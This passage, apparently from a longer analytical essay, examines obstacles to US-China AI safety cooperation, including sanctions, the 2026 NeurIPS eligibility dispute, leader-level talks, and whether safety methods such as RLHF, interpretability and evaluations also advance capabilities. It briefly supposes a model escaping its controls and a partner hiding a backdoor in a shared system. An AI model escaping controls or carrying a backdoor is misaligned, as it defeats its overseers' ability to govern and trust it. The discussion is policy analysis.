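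Official and semi-official documents have also drawn support from both countries. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, published in May 2024. A year later, researchers from American and Chinese institutions contributed to the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research.

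Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between coordination, in which the parties state shared goals and pursue them separately, and collaboration, in which they work together. By that definition, the dialogues and declarations are mostly coordination. They are easier to sustain under scrutiny because nobody has to hand over unpublished code or a private test, and because the best-known participants are senior scientists with less to lose than a doctoral student. Staff of the Safe AI Forum co-wrote the paper, and they have an interest in cooperation because the forum helps run the dialogues.

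AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, offer a better route to collaboration. The British and American institutes have tested models together. In November 2024 the United States convened an international network of these institutes, with nine countries and the European Union as members. China was not a member, and had no obvious equivalent institute at the time.

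A possible Chinese counterpart to the American AI safety institute appeared in February 2025, when several Chinese research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called its emergence "a pivotal moment" for the governance of advanced AI in China, but warned of difficulties at home and growing geopolitical tension. The association could explain China's views abroad, but it is not known to have tested a model jointly with the American institute. Fear of exposing secrets may be one reason, since thoroughly testing whether a model can help make weapons requires information that both governments guard. Washington also built the international network of AI safety institutes around partners it already trusted.

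### How American rules reach safety work

The Entity List is the clearest example of how a security measure can affect a safety partnership. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, helped organise the Beijing dialogue in March 2024. A year later the US Commerce Department put it on the list, citing China's military modernisation. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, was the only Chinese company among the first signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and the department listed it the following January. Both organisations can still discuss published safety research with Americans, but sharing unpublished tools or tests may require a licence, a question many university lawyers would rather avoid.

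Funding conditions are stricter. Under the NSF's planned ban, American grant holders could not use their grants to study the safety of AI models with either organisation. The 2024 science agreement also leaves out AI, including safety research. However, many safety researchers work for companies or non-profit groups that do not depend on federal grants. The number of safety projects these limits have stopped is unknown.

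American visa rules make it harder to meet in person. Organisers can avoid this problem by meeting outside the United States. NeurIPS 2026 has its main meeting in Sydney, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris, so a researcher from Beijing can attend the main meeting without an American visa. But an American foundation runs the conference and must follow American sanctions law wherever it meets.

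Company policies limit access to the models. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, partly over security concerns. Chinese safety researchers therefore have few authorised ways to test the leading closed American models, while Americans can download and test Chinese open models without needing permission. The June 2026 directive similarly barred Anthropic's own foreign staff from two models for a brief period, whatever they worked on. American companies also have commercial reasons to limit access, especially since rivals may use the models' answers for distillation.

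Self-censorship is the hardest effect to measure. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities". He said he had seen very few collaborations, if any. Another professor, at a leading public university, publishes all his research openly but is careful with Chinese colleagues because he fears unwanted attention. He also finds it very hard to get applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

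WIRED's 141 papers show that Ren's impression does not hold for the whole field, though his own colleagues may well have stopped. The shortage of applicants could also reflect better opportunities in China. The surveys found widespread fear among Chinese American scientists but included no questions specifically about AI safety. It is reasonable to expect safety researchers to react like other computer scientists, but nobody has shown how many joint safety projects they gave up.

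### The NeurIPS dispute

The most public dispute began with an error about sanctions. On 23 March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS published a handbook for authors which said that the NeurIPS foundation could not provide services, including peer review, editing and publishing, to sanctioned organisations. The handbook linked to a sanctions search tool run by the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026).

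The tool covers several lists, some with much narrower restrictions than the SDN list. For instance, the Treasury may forbid Americans to invest in a Chinese company but still let them edit its engineers' papers. Authors who followed the link could conclude that NeurIPS had banned Huawei, SenseTime and many other Chinese organisations. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reported that the tool also included the Entity List, and pointed out that none of the restrictions beyond the SDN list covers academic publishing or conferences.

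The rule was new in practice, because NeurIPS had previously barred only organisations on the SDN list, according to Eduardo Baptista of Reuters. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026) quotes the original handbook as referring to SDNs too. If that is right, the text was close to the old practice and the link changed its meaning. When researchers complained, the organisers at first defended the rule as a legal requirement, which made it look deliberate.

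On 25 March the China Computer Federation urged Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS or reviewing for it, and threatened to remove the conference from its recommended list if the organisers did not correct the rule. The Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott the next day, and the China Society of Image and Graphics also protested.

Scientists outside China also objected. Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, who had helped oversee reviewing every year since 2020, declined to do so again. He was one of at least six researchers who publicly turned down such a role. Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore refused to review papers, although her university was not on any sanctions list.

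On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, said in its *Statement* (2026) that it would accept no more applications to fund travel to NeurIPS 2026. It would spend the money on Chinese conferences or on foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars. It would also stop counting NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements" in applications for its projects, though it would still recognise a paper's influence if a Chinese scientific society had evaluated it.

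NeurIPS apologised later the same day, blaming a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers. It said it had never intended "to restrict participation beyond our mandatory compliance obligations" (NeurIPS, 2026), and it replaced the link. The corrected *Institutional Eligibility* notice says the conference will consider work from institutions that are on other sanctions lists but are not SDNs. It still excludes SDNs and anyone the foundation reasonably believes to be affiliated with one. The corrected notice mistakenly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

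The correction did not undo all the damage. CAST still had its policy in place in mid-April, according to The Wire China. A Chinese scientist who had once overseen reviewing for NeurIPS said many of his peers had decided not to submit because others in China might consider it "politically incorrect". Scientific bodies had begun asking the organisers of Chinese conferences how to compete better with foreign ones. Chinese institutions did not withdraw entirely, and the organising committee for December's conference still includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.

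The dispute matters for safety because NeurIPS also publishes safety research. By the 2025 conference, researchers from China had overtaken those from the United States in papers presented. No public count exists of safety papers that authors withheld, so the effect on that work is conjecture. The documented effect is on Chinese scientists' confidence, because they have seen that an American lawyer's mistake could exclude them for four days.

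The foundation feared breaking sanctions law. Espionage had little direct part in this, though the US government had imposed many of the sanctions for security reasons. The government can reduce such caution by saying clearly what it allows. The Transmitter notes that in 2004, OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers by authors in embargoed countries. Yasser Roudi of King's College London thought NeurIPS should have told authors whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption.

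### Proposed American bans

Some members of Congress have wanted broader restrictions than those NeurIPS imposed by mistake. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. His bill would ban AI technology imports from China and exports to it, as well as American investment in Chinese AI. It would also bar Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese organisations. Anyone who broke the trade ban could face up to 20 years in prison, the maximum under existing export law.

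The bill has not become law. Because it covers AI research in general, it would have banned joint projects both on preventing models from deceiving users and on making models more powerful. The later SAFE Research Act would have affected safety researchers through their grants.

Supporters of Hawley's ban on joint research can argue that a safety exemption would be hard to enforce. A researcher could describe almost any project as making a model more reliable, and a prosecutor would have trouble proving otherwise. The ban would have done little to stop distillation, which supporters can also cite in its defense. It would mostly have affected people who put their names on joint papers and whose work officials could already read.

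### Restrictions on the Chinese side

China's government also treats contact with foreigners as a security risk. In July 2023 it widened its counter-espionage law, which had focused on state secrets and intelligence, to cover other documents, data, materials and items "related to national security and interests", a phrase the law does not closely define. The law also lets the authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they might endanger national security abroad.

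A Chinese scientist cannot easily tell whether the law covers a test showing that a domestic model helps hackers. The result could embarrass a company and reveal a weakness, so a cautious employer might forbid the scientist to share it. There seems to be no public case of Chinese authorities using the law against an AI safety researcher, so its effect on safety research is plausible but unproven.

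In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that Washington would detain an executive and use the case in negotiations. Those who went anyway were told to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities afterwards. Soon after, The Information reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Beijing published no rule, so it is unclear how many people the advice covers or whether it applies to safety meetings in third countries.

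Reuters (2026) cited reports in March that China had barred two executives of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving the country. Regulators were reviewing whether Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese-founded company had broken investment rules. The case concerned the sale of a company, so it is poor evidence of a policy on espionage. Seeing executives barred from leaving may still make researchers more reluctant to work with foreign partners.

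CAST's response to NeurIPS also shows that Chinese institutions can use funding and career rewards as American agencies do. One Chinese researcher told The Wire China that deciding whether to submit a paper was difficult because his co-authors faced different constraints in their own countries and companies. A joint safety paper needs approval, or at least tolerance, on both sides, so the more cautious side decides whether it goes ahead. China's restrictions are harder to study than America's because many are private instructions that outsiders can't count and courts don't review in public.

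### Official talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first discussed AI when they met in November 2023, and they agreed to hold talks between officials. Before those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, American officials said that they would not negotiate over measures to protect American technology and that the talks would not promote technical collaboration. In Geneva, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement.

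The Chinese complaint left less room to discuss safety, but the American conditions had already ruled out joint research. According to Bucknall and colleagues, officials planned further rounds but held none before Biden left office. In November 2024, he and Xi did agree that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say the leaders also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command systems, but the White House's account at the time did not go that far.

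The official dialogue then lapsed for more than a year, until Presidents Trump and Xi resumed it in 2026. At the White House in September, they agreed to set up a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

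US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most detailed account of the plan on 10 November, when he spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The new dialogue would also aim to prevent misunderstandings and keep humans in charge of the technology. He warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. An exchange of testing methods would go well beyond what Washington had been willing to discuss in Geneva.

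A week later, public statements did not explain who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such a channel is useful only if a government will admit to an incident. An American official might hesitate to tell Beijing how a model escaped its controls, because the explanation could reveal a vulnerability or an unannounced ability. Chinese officials would have the same worry.

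Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day Washington's new rule on chips in overseas data centres took effect. The Chinese account of the meeting promised closer cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The White House had not yet published its own account. Unlike the Chinese delegation in Geneva, the leaders kept chips out of the public part of their discussion. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* noted that neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account mentioned the subject.

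Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". That would extend the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons. However, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes a more general account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi urged the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Without a shared text, it is difficult to know what either army must do differently.

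BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on managing AI safety, but did not describe the guardrails, and other reports did not confirm them. The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His remarks make it less likely that the agreement was ambitious, though he could oppose a global regulator and still accept a few limits agreed with China. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in December.

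### Is espionage the main obstacle?

The record of these talks supports a rival explanation, that governments cooperate little because they distrust each other and want different things. At least two obstacles would remain even if both countries stopped spying. In Geneva, American officials wanted to discuss misuse, while Chinese officials wanted relief from technology restrictions. Trump's main public objection to guardrails is that they could slow American companies.

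The Cold War also suggests that rivals can cooperate despite espionage. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation with the Soviet Union, as Bucknall and colleagues recount. The two countries later worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements. Each spied on the other throughout, but both saw a benefit and could limit what they revealed.

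An espionage scandal did not prevent the Shenzhen meeting either. The meeting took place soon after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia over an alleged Chinese spy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China's foreign ministry had called the spying claims groundless, and Nvidia had said its board had no reason to think company secrets were compromised. Bessent said the leaders did not discuss the matter.

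Fear of losing technology is part of the broader distrust between the United States and China. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint safety work could strengthen a rival's AI, expose sensitive information about national infrastructure, or let a partner hide a backdoor in a shared system. Only some of these risks involve espionage, but any of them may lead an official to reject a project. Companies would hold back too, because American laboratories have commercial reasons to keep unpublished methods even from each other.

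For governments and companies, low trust and competing aims are probably greater obstacles than espionage fears. Espionage fears matter more in universities, where many researchers already want to work together but a funding rule or a nervous lawyer can stop them. Most of the evidence for this comes from AI research in general rather than safety research. A survey asking safety researchers in both countries which joint projects they had dropped, and why, would provide better evidence about safety collaboration than another count of papers.

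## Can AI safety research be separated from capability research?

Governments have a technical as well as a diplomatic reason to hesitate over joint safety work. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more useful, and a rival who learns the method gets both benefits. Researchers call this side effect a capability externality. Bucknall and colleagues point out that it can hurt the leading country in two ways. Publishing a training method may advance the whole field, including developers whom no government wants to help, while giving a partner a private tool may narrow the gap between the two countries.

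*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, describes four ways safety work can strengthen a rival. A developer can use a safety method directly to improve a model, turn a safety test into training material, or build on a scientific insight. Safer systems may also encourage people to use AI for riskier jobs.

### Training models on human preferences

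Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the plainest example of direct dual use. Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text but not to answer questions helpfully. They then train it in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts.
2. People compare the answers and mark the ones they prefer, following the developer's instructions.
3. Developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, r. The predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean 50 per cent and a lead of two points means about 88 per cent.
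4. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which might otherwise learn strange text that fools the reward model.

Nothing in these steps is specific to safety. They can make a model safer, if the raters prefer a refusal when someone asks how to make a nerve agent, or better at programming, if the raters prefer code that works. RAND adds that the same method can teach a model to support either freedom and equality or Chinese Communist Party ideology.

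Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model much more useful. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT experiments, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained partly with RLHF to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But researchers have published work on RLHF since 2017, and Chinese developers use it too, so an American who explained the basic method to a colleague in Beijing today would give away very little.

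### Tests that become training material

RAND's example of repurposing is a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks. Such a test might put a model on a simulated company network, ask it to find a hidden password, and use a program to check whether it succeeded. A safety team would run the test to measure the danger. Another developer could use the same tasks, network and program to train a model, running the test thousands of times and rewarding each success. The program would replace the human raters used in RLHF.

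The example is hypothetical, and RAND does not name a developer that has done this. The risk also depends on what the test contains. A large set of laboratory problems with experts' step-by-step solutions would be much better training material than a short list of multiple-choice questions about viruses, which would teach a model little beyond the answers.

Safety testers also need to find the limits of what a model can do, because a less thorough test would make it look safer than it is. They may give it better prompts, extra tools or more training, which is called elicitation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on testing for dangerous abilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities "could be sensitive to share". A good elicitation method is also a way to get more out of a model,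 so more thorough testing tends to produce more that a rival could use.

### From interpretability to more efficient models

Researchers often work on interpretability for safety reasons. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers must understand the inner workings of models much better to deal with risks such as deception. But RAND says that interpretability findings have in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are cheaper to build but no safer.

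The clearest case begins with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), an Anthropic paper. A transformer contains attention heads, components that look back through the text for useful words. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head finds the word that followed the earlier "cat" and makes the model more likely to predict "sat" again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that this takes two heads working together. The first adds information to each word about the word before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". The induction head then looks for a word marked as following the current one. Experiments that disabled induction heads in small models showed that these heads help a model learn from examples in its prompt.

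*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to state space models. Attention compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state space model instead carries a running summary forward, which takes much less computation for long texts, but these models were worse at language. To find out why, the researchers used two artificial tasks. In the induction task, the model had to recall which symbol had followed a special marker. In associative recall, it saw pairs such as "a 2" and "c 4" and had to give the right number when a letter came up again.

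Fu and colleagues credit the Anthropic team with arguing that such skills explain most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt. Two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly on the tasks. The researchers concluded that these designs were poor at remembering what followed a particular symbol and at comparing distant symbols, so they built a new layer, H3, to do both. They also measured perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next word (lower is better).

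| Model | Induction task, % correct | Associative recall, % correct | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.6 |

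The original paper supports RAND's claim, because an interpretability finding helped engineers diagnose a weakness and fix most of it. But the paper also shows that this help was limited. Gated State Spaces, which had failed the induction task without attention layers, also beat the transformer once it had two of them, so most of the hybrid's success came from mixing the two designs. Much of H3's training speed came from separate engineering for graphics chips.

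*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023), a second case from an overlapping team, used tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" to design its model. With 335 million parameters, the model matched a transformer while using 20 per cent less computing power for training. That is like having 25 per cent more chips, which would matter to a Chinese developer who cannot buy enough of them.

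But savings in small models often shrink or vanish in large ones, and there seems to be no public evidence that a leading model relies on H3 or Hyena. Still, Tri Dao, one of H3's lead authors, later helped design Mamba, a better-known model that builds on the idea. A ban on working with Chinese scientists would not have kept any of this from China, because the researchers published it.

### Safer systems and riskier jobs

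RAND's last concern is that better "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously", even if the safety research does not improve a model's abilities at all. If commanders or power companies trust a system more, they may give it work they would previously have kept for people.

A safer AI agent could cause more total harm if it is used much more. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of 100, and a company gives it 1,000 tasks a year. The company can expect ten serious mistakes a year. If a new monitoring tool cuts the rate to one in 1,000 and the company responds by giving the agent 20,000 tasks a year, it can expect 20. In this example, use has to grow more than tenfold before total harm rises. If the company had planned to give the agent 20,000 tasks anyway, the tool would prevent 180 serious mistakes a year.

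American officials had a similar worry about nuclear weapons. They did not give Pakistan the devices that prevent unauthorised detonation, because they feared that better control would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND warns that if China trusts its AI more, China could become a stronger competitor, an unreliable military system could start a crisis, or an accident could spread beyond China's borders.

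This is the hardest of the four concerns to rule out, because even advice on risk management could have the same effect. It is also the most speculative, since RAND gives no example of a safety improvement that led an army to use AI more recklessly. The argument is strongest if caution keeps China from using AI in dangerous settings. If competition is pushing China to use it there anyway, withholding safety research makes an accident more likely.

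### How researchers measured the overlap

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure how far safety and capability go together, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it used models from 2024 and earlier. The researchers examined whether developers could improve their safety scores simply by building a more capable model. They defined "safetywashing" as presenting such a gain as progress on safety.

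They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the tests on a common scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to weight the tests so that the weighted totals spread the models out as widely as possible. Each model's total was its capability score, and this one number captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results.

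The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It runs from 1 for identical order to −1 for reverse order. If no models tie, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

The example below uses five of the study's real capability scores and invented scores for two safety tests, with ranks in brackets.

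| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Resistance to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 4.58 (1) | 71 (1) | 40 (4) |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.10 (2) | 58 (3) | 55 (2) |
| Llama-2 7B | −1.86 (3) | 60 (2) | 70 (1) |
| Gemma-1.1 2B | −4.07 (4) | 41 (4) | 35 (5) |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | −7.56 (5) | 30 (5) | 50 (3) |

The quiz ranks the models as a capability test would, except that two models swap places, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For resistance to attacks, the squared differences add up to 18 and the correlation is only 0.1.

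Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. The correlation was 82 per cent for ETHICS (a test of moral knowledge), 81 per cent for TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions) and 79 per cent for MT-Bench (which is meant to reflect the answers people prefer). The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40 per cent as low.

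Some safety scores improved as models became more capable, but others got worse. The correlation between capability and avoiding sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's opinion back to them, was −67 per cent. It was −87.5 per cent for a test that gives higher marks to models with less knowledge useful for biological weapons. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks was only weakly related to capability, at −31 per cent.

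### What later studies confirmed and corrected

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that a single number predicts most benchmark scores well. It also cites an analysis that found a second pattern, common in Claude models, of strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. A single score can therefore hide specialised skills.

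*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and partly confirmed the earlier result. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly linked to capability tests than to other benchmarks for the same concept, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the link to capability was negative. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

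Refusal was an exception because neither refusing harmful requests nor refusing harmless ones simply followed general ability. Models that did more of one tended to do more of the other. The study also found that benchmarks often gave similar results because they shared a format. When another AI model marked the answers, the scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks better than the subject did. Some of the overlap Ren and colleagues found may therefore come from comparing one multiple-choice test with another. That cannot explain the MT-Bench result, because models write free answers on that test and another model marks them.

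In the preprint *Safety, or Just Capability?*, five independent researchers (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) show how much the choice of score matters. On R-Judge, one of their benchmarks, models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. The correlation with MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 0.71 when the researchers averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they counted safe records alone. The second correlation had been 0.85 in their first nine models, before they expanded the sample to 20. With so few models, a strong correlation can easily arise by chance.

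Weak models can also look safe because they are incompetent. AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and its main score does not distinguish refusing the task from trying and failing. The safest of 18 models on this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest on a test of graduate-level science. Wang and colleagues do not say how often it tried and failed, but any such failures would make it look safer on this score.

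### Why correlation does not show transfer

None of these correlations shows that sharing a safety method also transfers capability. They compare different models, which vary in size, training data and developer. Large models may do well on both mathematics and truthfulness because their developers spent more on training them. That would not mean that a technique for reducing falsehoods improves a model's mathematics, or that a Chinese laboratory could use it to build a more capable model.

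Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy across chat models, because it rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence. But if a researcher lowers an overconfident model's stated confidence without changing its answers, its Brier score improves while its accuracy stays the same. A method can therefore improve a score that is closely correlated with capability without making the model more capable.

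Safety research can also lead to capability gains. In the best-documented case, interpretability work on induction heads helped engineers build a more efficient model. *Safetywashing*, the best-known study measuring how safety and capabilities are related, did not cover interpretability because the field had no well-established benchmarks.

A better test is to measure one model's safety and capability before and after applying the safety method. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this practice but doubt that it can prevent safetywashing, because developers under pressure will ignore it. That is a fair objection to relying on the test for public claims about safety, but researchers can still use it to judge a particular method. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, gives some reason to expect good results from such tests. It reports that training aimed at safe behaviour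 reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general gains in capability would predict.

Such a test would settle the question only for direct use. It could not show what another engineer will think of after reading a paper, whether an army will trust a safer system too much, or whether the rival already has the method, as Chinese developers do with RLHF.

### What is a few months' lead worth?

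RAND argues that sharing could matter even if it speeds up a rival only slightly. A technical lead of a few months might be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. If the pace doubled, a three-month lead would represent as much progress as a six-month lead does now. On this view, the United States should be careful about sharing even those results that China would eventually find on its own.

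The reply is that China's researchers are skilled enough to make most of the same discoveries, so secrecy only delays them. RAND accepts that this is partly true. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI first showed o1, a similar reasoning model whose training method OpenAI had not published. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distillation, so R1 is imperfect evidence of independent discovery, but keeping the method secret still gave OpenAI only a short lead.

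The two positions are compatible, since one concerns the value of a delay and the other its length. A delay of a few months could matter a lot for a method that would immediately make a model better at attacking computer networks. It matters much less for a finding that a developer would need years to turn into a product, and not at all for one that is already public. RAND's argument is therefore a good reason to check what each project would reveal, but not to refuse all technical work.

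A lead in AI improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work rather than to race further ahead. A government with a six-month lead, for example, could test its systems more carefully. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if competition doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before the next one replaces it.

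Secrecy delays a rival's safety work along with its capabilities. If American researchers find a reliable way to detect deception in a model and keep it secret for six months, Chinese companies will probably go on releasing models without testing them this way.

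## Which safety work could rivals share, and with what safeguards?

American officials once faced a similar choice about nuclear weapons. Their engineers knew how to make warheads harder to misuse, and a rival with better control over its weapons would be less likely to start a war by accident. But sharing that knowledge might also teach the rival something about building warheads. Washington shared some of it with the Soviet Union but later withheld it from China and Pakistan.

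### Locks for a rival's warheads

In the early 1960s, Washington described permissive action links to Moscow. These are locks built into nuclear weapons so that soldiers cannot arm them without a code controlled by the national leadership. A thief or a rebellious officer could therefore hold a warhead without being able to set it off. Both countries stood to gain, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

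Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a general account of such decisions in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). One country can describe a simple safety device to another, which can then build its own. A complex device requires close contact between the two countries' engineers, which can expose secrets about the weapon that contains the device.

The distinction applies fairly well to AI. A company can explain in one sentence that two employees must approve any copying of model weights. Handing over a monitoring system tuned to its own model would be much harder, because engineers on both sides would have to discuss how that model behaves.

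In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recounts that China asked Harold Agnew for help with locks for its nuclear weapons in the early 1980s. Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was visiting China's nuclear test site as a private citizen. He passed the request on, but Energy Department officials said the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Their reason was weak, because the treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, and China had tested a bomb in 1964 and counted as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition.

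RAND explains the American decisions differently. Soviet and American experts had dealt with each other before, but a lack of earlier contact hindered cooperation with China. The same lack hindered cooperation with Pakistan, as did the fear of riskier deployment. RAND concludes that American and Chinese AI experts should start talking now, before their governments need them to cooperate. Ding's account suggests that talking may not be enough, because even experts who trust each other may be unable to explain a complex device without revealing secrets.

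Refusing to share the locks may not have kept them from China for long. By 1994, Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, and his colleagues thought Russia might have helped China with them.

### The laboratory exchange that ended in 1999

Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories got to know each other in the 1980s. Yu Min, often called the father of China's hydrogen bomb, visited Los Alamos in 1988, and five Americans toured the Chinese test site in 1990. The Americans also used these visits to gather information. Agnew had taken rock samples home, with his hosts' permission, to help Los Alamos interpret seismic signals from Chinese tests. Three of the five visitors in 1990 had links to American intelligence analysis.

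In 1994 the US government approved a formal exchange between the laboratories. Hecker had proposed it partly because he thought the safety of Chinese warheads depended too heavily on careful handling. If the conventional explosives in one went off by accident, they might set off a nuclear explosion, which American designers try to make impossible. He wanted to begin with basic science and nuclear safeguards (the measurements and records that show whether nuclear material is missing) and to include work on weapon safety.

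The State Department approved a narrower programme on safeguards and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, supervised by officials from six government bodies. According to Hecker, most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting nuclear material.

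These limits reduced the risk, but they also moved the work away from the people who designed China's warheads. Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons academy, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks. The designers most wanted to share basic science, which would also have helped them most. Hu admitted that cooperation would let China improve its science more cheaply.

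Friendly contact did not make the Chinese fully open either. Hecker found the academy's scientists candid when he visited in October 1994, but he later learned that they had tested a new warhead design that same week.

An espionage scandal ended the exchange. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. The committee later turned to the weapons laboratories. An informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995 with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The Cox Report, finished in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear weapons.

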